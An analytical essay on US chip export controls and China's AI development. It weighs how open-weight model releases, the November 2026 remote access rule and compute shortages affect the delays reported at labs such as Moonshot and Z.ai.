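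Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser had described a more general aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that it needed the largest possible lead in advanced logic and memory chips. Because a lead is relative, Chinese models can improve every year without defeating this aim, as long as American ones improve faster. Sullivan also said that the restrictions on Russia had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as keep technology from it.

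The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its October 2023 rule that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses. WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules* quotes Kendler, a Commerce Department official, describing the targets as "building block technologies" for the supercomputing capacity China sought.

The clearest statement that chip controls aim at the capacity to train and run new models comes from outside government. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei said he did not believe the controls were designed to keep "a few tens of thousands of chips" from China. He wanted to deny China the millions of chips he expected the most powerful AI to need in 2026 or 2027. His goal was to prevent military dominance, and he thought everyone should still get the benefits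 of AI in science and medicine. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the controls.

RAND likewise argues that controls can affect a whole ecosystem of companies more easily than they can affect a single training run. It compares AI systems to virtual employees and expects the country with more chips to employ more of them. It puts American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, although its figures for the two countries' shares imply a ratio closer to six.

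The second Trump administration added a commercial aim. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, described in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), calls for selling other countries American chips, models and applications together. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, equated winning the AI race with market share. On this view, publishing an American open-weight model advances the policy because it can help increase that share.

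The older aims remain, however. Krishnan had defended the H20 restrictions of April 2025 by citing concern about what could happen to chips once they were in China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that when BIS announced the remote access rule in November 2026, it said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

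Apart from commercial aims, officials have wanted to deny China particular capabilities, slow the training of its future models, and limit how much AI it can deploy. A published model most directly threatens the first aim. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China* reports Z.ai's claim that its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws. That score was higher than that of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on this one measure. Chip controls can no longer keep that skill out of a listed country, because anyone with a couple of servers can run the published weights. But the weights do not supply the chips needed to train GLM-5.3's successor or to run the model for millions of people.

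### What can an actor train, download and run?

A simple model separates an actor's capability stock, the models it already holds and can run, from its capacity to train and run more:

usable capability = the smaller of R and (the larger of T and O)

T is the quality of the best model the actor can train, O is the quality of the best model it can download, and R is the quality of the best model it can run for everyone who needs it. A team of analysts with two servers can run almost any open model, so its R is very high. R is much lower for a government that has to serve a population with the same two servers.

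When R is not the limit, we can measure quality by how many months an actor is behind the leader:

months behind = the smaller of d and L

Here d is the delay if the actor relies on its own training, and L is the lag of the best open model. The table assumes that everyone has the same methods and that the methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. It compares an open lag of four months, about the average Epoch AI measured in early 2026, with a pessimistic lag of twelve months.

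| Training compute, as a share of the leader's | Months behind without downloads | With a 4-month open lag | With a 12-month open lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| A tenth | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| A hundredth | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| A thousandth | 36 | 4 | 12 |

Controls can therefore delay an actor by no more than the open lag for any use that needs few chips. Cutting a laboratory's compute from a hundredth of the leader's to a thousandth adds a year to the time it needs to train an equal model, but the laboratory can download an equal open model just as soon as before. If open models are four months behind, a laboratory with a third of the leader's compute gets an equal model sooner by downloading it than by training it. If they are twelve months behind, that laboratory saves no time by downloading, while one with a hundredth of the leader's compute saves a year.

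This limit on the delay lasts only as long as somebody keeps publishing new model weights. If the leading open developers started keeping their best models closed, or Beijing refused them export licences, people could keep the weights they had already downloaded but would fall further behind each month.

For mass deployment, R is usually the limit. Giving 100 million people short answers with Mistral Large 4 takes about 86,000 H100s, by the earlier estimate. A country with 23,000 could download the model for free, but to reach that many people it would have to serve something like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about a quarter as many active parameters. A better open release wouldn't help unless it also took little compute to run.

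China as a whole is in a much stronger position. The dies TSMC made for Huawei would alone provide more than ten times the computing power those short answers need. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop China from offering ordinary chatbots to most of its population. They are more likely to limit agents and long reasoning, which can use hundreds of times as much compute per person, particularly while companies also need the chips for training.

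An actor that relies on downloads also can't take the lead, because it is always at least L months behind. Even theft would not give it a lasting lead. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals finished weights and research secrets from American companies but stays three to six months behind until 2028 because it has less compute. This is a forecast and not evidence, but it illustrates the difference between obtaining a model and being able to train the next one.

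### Whose model has to be better than whose?

A release weakens the controls in this way only if the published model is better than any the recipient can train itself (L is smaller than d). The effect therefore depends on who publishes the model and who downloads it.

For China as a country, the condition mostly fails in 2026, because Chinese companies have already trained the best open models it can download. AI Frontiers called the risk from publishing American weights "largely theoretical" for this reason, but warned that it could become real if the United States regained the lead in open models.

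Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones. If an American company published a three-month-old model, China would gain three months at once, whereas a nine-month-old model would add nothing to China's best. After that, the pace of Chinese progress would again depend on China's own chips and research, except where the downloaded model could be used in that research or help train the next student model.

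The condition can hold for one skill even when it fails overall. For instance, an American open model that was weaker than Kimi K3 at most things but better at biology would add to what Chinese laboratories could do in biology. The condition can also hold for one organisation within China. A Chinese university or military institute with few chips gains as much from Moonshot's releases as a foreign one does.

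Actors with the least training capacity, such as an institute in Russia or Iran, gain from almost any strong open release, because models they trained themselves would trail the leader by far longer than open models plausibly would. Chip controls can still affect such an institute through the companies whose models it downloads. If Moonshot were the only publisher and its models were four months behind the leader on release day, a release every six months would leave the institute seven months behind on average. If chip shortages stretched the interval to a year, the average would rise to ten months, and the institute would be sixteen months behind just before each new release. Other open developers would fill some of the gap, but many of them are Chinese too.

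### Delays after the November rule

Moonshot may soon provide a test. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were decisive in developing Kimi K3. The remote access rule may delay K4, but it cannot restrict K3 because that model's weights are already online.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, is a Reuters report from 26 November 2026, a week after the rule took effect. Its most important claims come from unnamed sources.

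| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date | Two unnamed people |
| American safeguards against distillation are part of the reason | One of the two |
| The new US rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 | The same person |
| Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing | One unnamed person |
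| Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027 | The same person |
| Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta | Another unnamed person |

Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Later stories mostly repeat these claims without independently confirming them. People close to the companies may also have reasons to emphasise the harm, such as hoping that Washington will grant licences. However, Moonshot's public release dates do show a six-month interval: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

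The rule also can't have caused GLM-5.5's existing delay, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres already serving covered companies were still in their 90-day grace period. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that BIS will consider these data centres' licence applications case by case. The predicted longer delays therefore depend on how many licences BIS refuses.

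Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on distillation and limits on remote computing affect different stages of training. He expected limits on distillation to affect some laboratories sooner, because they use other companies' outputs in post-training for the models they release between flagships. He expected limits on remote computing to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. This suggests that after the rule, Chinese companies might continue to release improved versions of existing models but take longer to produce the next generation.

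Z.ai's releases partly fit Chan's account. Three days before the Reuters report, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while its flagship GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion, remained unfinished. But Reuters' source also blamed safeguards against distillation for part of GLM-5.5's delay, so the two kinds of limit may overlap more than Chan implies. A flagship also needs post-training, and a company may wait for good data rather than release a disappointing model.

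### How much compute does China rent?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh. This is a projection, and companies often don't disclose what they rent.

If the rule removed the entire quarter and every Chinese laboratory lost the same share, the loss would set them back about a month and a half, assuming methods improve tenfold a year. Losing a third would set them back about two months. The delay predicted for Moonshot is much longer because the loss would not be evenly spread. According to Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, quoted by VOA, Moonshot and Alibaba relied more heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers used a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware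 at home. If training time determines how often Moonshot releases models, a doubling of the interval between releases would mean it had lost about half its training compute.

The company's reported behaviour is consistent with a shortage. Reuters' sources say it has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The Business Times cites a report in The Information that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A company that could get most of what it needed from published models would have little reason to look this hard for chips.

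The rule may still fail, because smugglers may find new routes. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, despite the export ban. Singh takes this claim from a social media post and offers no independent confirmation. If it is true, the controls were failing badly, but it also suggests that the companies didn't think older chips and published models were good enough.

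### Does scarcity make developers better?

Critics of the controls point to what Chinese companies achieved under them. Brookings argued in January 2025 that the rules might be speeding up Chinese AI. It reasoned that DeepSeek's engineers had to find more efficient ways to train, while companies with almost unlimited chips have little reason to use them carefully. Once China can make its own leading chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods.

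*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, which was the largest open mixture-of-experts model when the company published it and its training code in November 2024. According to the documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Tencent used free software that splits a model's weights and the other data needed for training among many chips, so no single chip has to hold them all. It also used shorter 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can overcome a hardware-based threshold.

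The example does show that Chinese companies could train a strong model on permitted chips. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it has only about 15% on the arithmetic that matters most in pretraining. A laboratory would therefore need six or seven H20s to replace one H100. Tencent could afford that for one model, but the extra chips and electricity would be a heavier burden for a company training a much larger model, or several at once.

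Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chips are an outdated chokepoint because smugglers get chips past the controls, developers now improve models in many ways besides adding compute, and countries gain most from AI by spreading it through the economy. The last point supports controls as much as it undermines them. Using AI across an economy takes many chips unless small models are good enough, and Chatham House thinks they increasingly are.

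Chatham House proposes supplementing chip controls by checking who uses advanced systems through the cloud and restricting the queries people can run. The remote access rule has since introduced something like the user checks. Restricting queries works only when a company hosts the model, so it would not affect someone who had downloaded the weights.

Critics can also point to the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that American models' lead fell from 12–14 months to roughly two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. It adds that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Other measurements put the gap at four to eight months. The OpenRouter figures are also weak evidence of China's capacity because, as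 AI Frontiers points out, many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips.

The narrower gap still doesn't fit a simple compute argument. By current estimates, the largest Chinese training runs use about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Grok 4 did. If Chinese and American methods were equal and improved tenfold a year, Chinese companies should be about 17 months behind, twice the longest recent estimate for open models. Grok 4's training may have used compute poorly. GPT-5 used only about five times as much compute as the largest Chinese runs, which would imply a delay of eight months. Chinese developers may also have better methods than assumed here, or learn a lot from the outputs of American models. If so, chip controls delay them less than their shortage of chips would suggest.

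### When would the controls start to bite?

Defenders reply that the critics judged the controls too early. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to the House science committee that DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which the first rule still allowed.

Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was a half to a third of what the major American companies had. He therefore thought DeepSeek had been nearly as well supplied as they were, and that export controls were not the main reason for its efficiency. This directly challenges Brookings, because if DeepSeek was not short of chips, its success is not evidence that a shortage helps, nor is it evidence that controls work.

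Amodei's other reply resembles the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Companies typically spend more on training when methods improve, and an American company that reads about DeepSeek's methods can apply them to far more chips. By this argument, a chip shortage may make Chinese engineers more inventive without bringing China closer to the frontier, though this assumes that the methods become public.

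Chips also last for years, so a ban on new sales takes time to have much effect. In a simple example, two countries start with equal computing power and methods. The leader's computing power then doubles every year, while controls keep the other's constant. If methods improve tenfold a year, the country under controls is less than four months behind after one year, about seven months behind after two years and eleven after three. A critic who judged the controls after one year would see almost no effect.

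Stockpiling delays the effect of export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected a request for longer notice of its rules because six months would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment. But RAND reports that news of the December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory leaked that July, and Chinese firms bought enough to last several years. RAND expects controls to matter more as training clusters grow. It estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more electricity and harder engineering.

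The timing reply is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the last loophole hid the effect and that the next rule will reveal it. The November rule makes this easier to test, because its supporters expect specific delays. The case for controls will be weaker if BIS refuses most licences and Kimi K4 still comes out in January 2027 and nearly matches the best American models. It will be stronger if K4 is delayed until the summer while developers with more chips at home keep to their schedules.

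### What do the developers say they lack?

Chinese developers' accounts mostly support the defenders of chip controls. DeepSeek attributed open models' weakness on difficult tasks partly to too little post-training compute. The person who described Moonshot's plans to Reuters said computing capacity within China could not make up for what the company would lose abroad. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* says that chip shortages slow the cycle of testing and improvement at Chinese laboratories, and that the large American lead in coding agents is not closing.

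Z.ai's latest release gives the critics some support, though. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with 2–3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, a company short of compute will have found a way to need less of it, much as Brookings predicted. Scarcity may have pushed Z.ai to look for the design, but the company still wants to finish its 3-trillion-parameter model.

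The critics' strongest long-term argument is that the controls help China's domestic chips improve. A Chinese company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have little reason to use Huawei's, which have less mature software. Under the controls it has to use them, and its engineers' work makes them better for everyone else. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that this shift had barely begun. Chinese developers had trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware the year before. Huawei was expected to make about 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of Chinese demand, and it had no plans for a chip that would match the H200 before the end of 2027.

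Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machinery may delay Huawei for longer. Chan nevertheless thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, even if the gap with American models widens first.

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips that year. If DeepSeek succeeds and publishes the weights, people elsewhere will be able to download a leading model trained largely without American chips.
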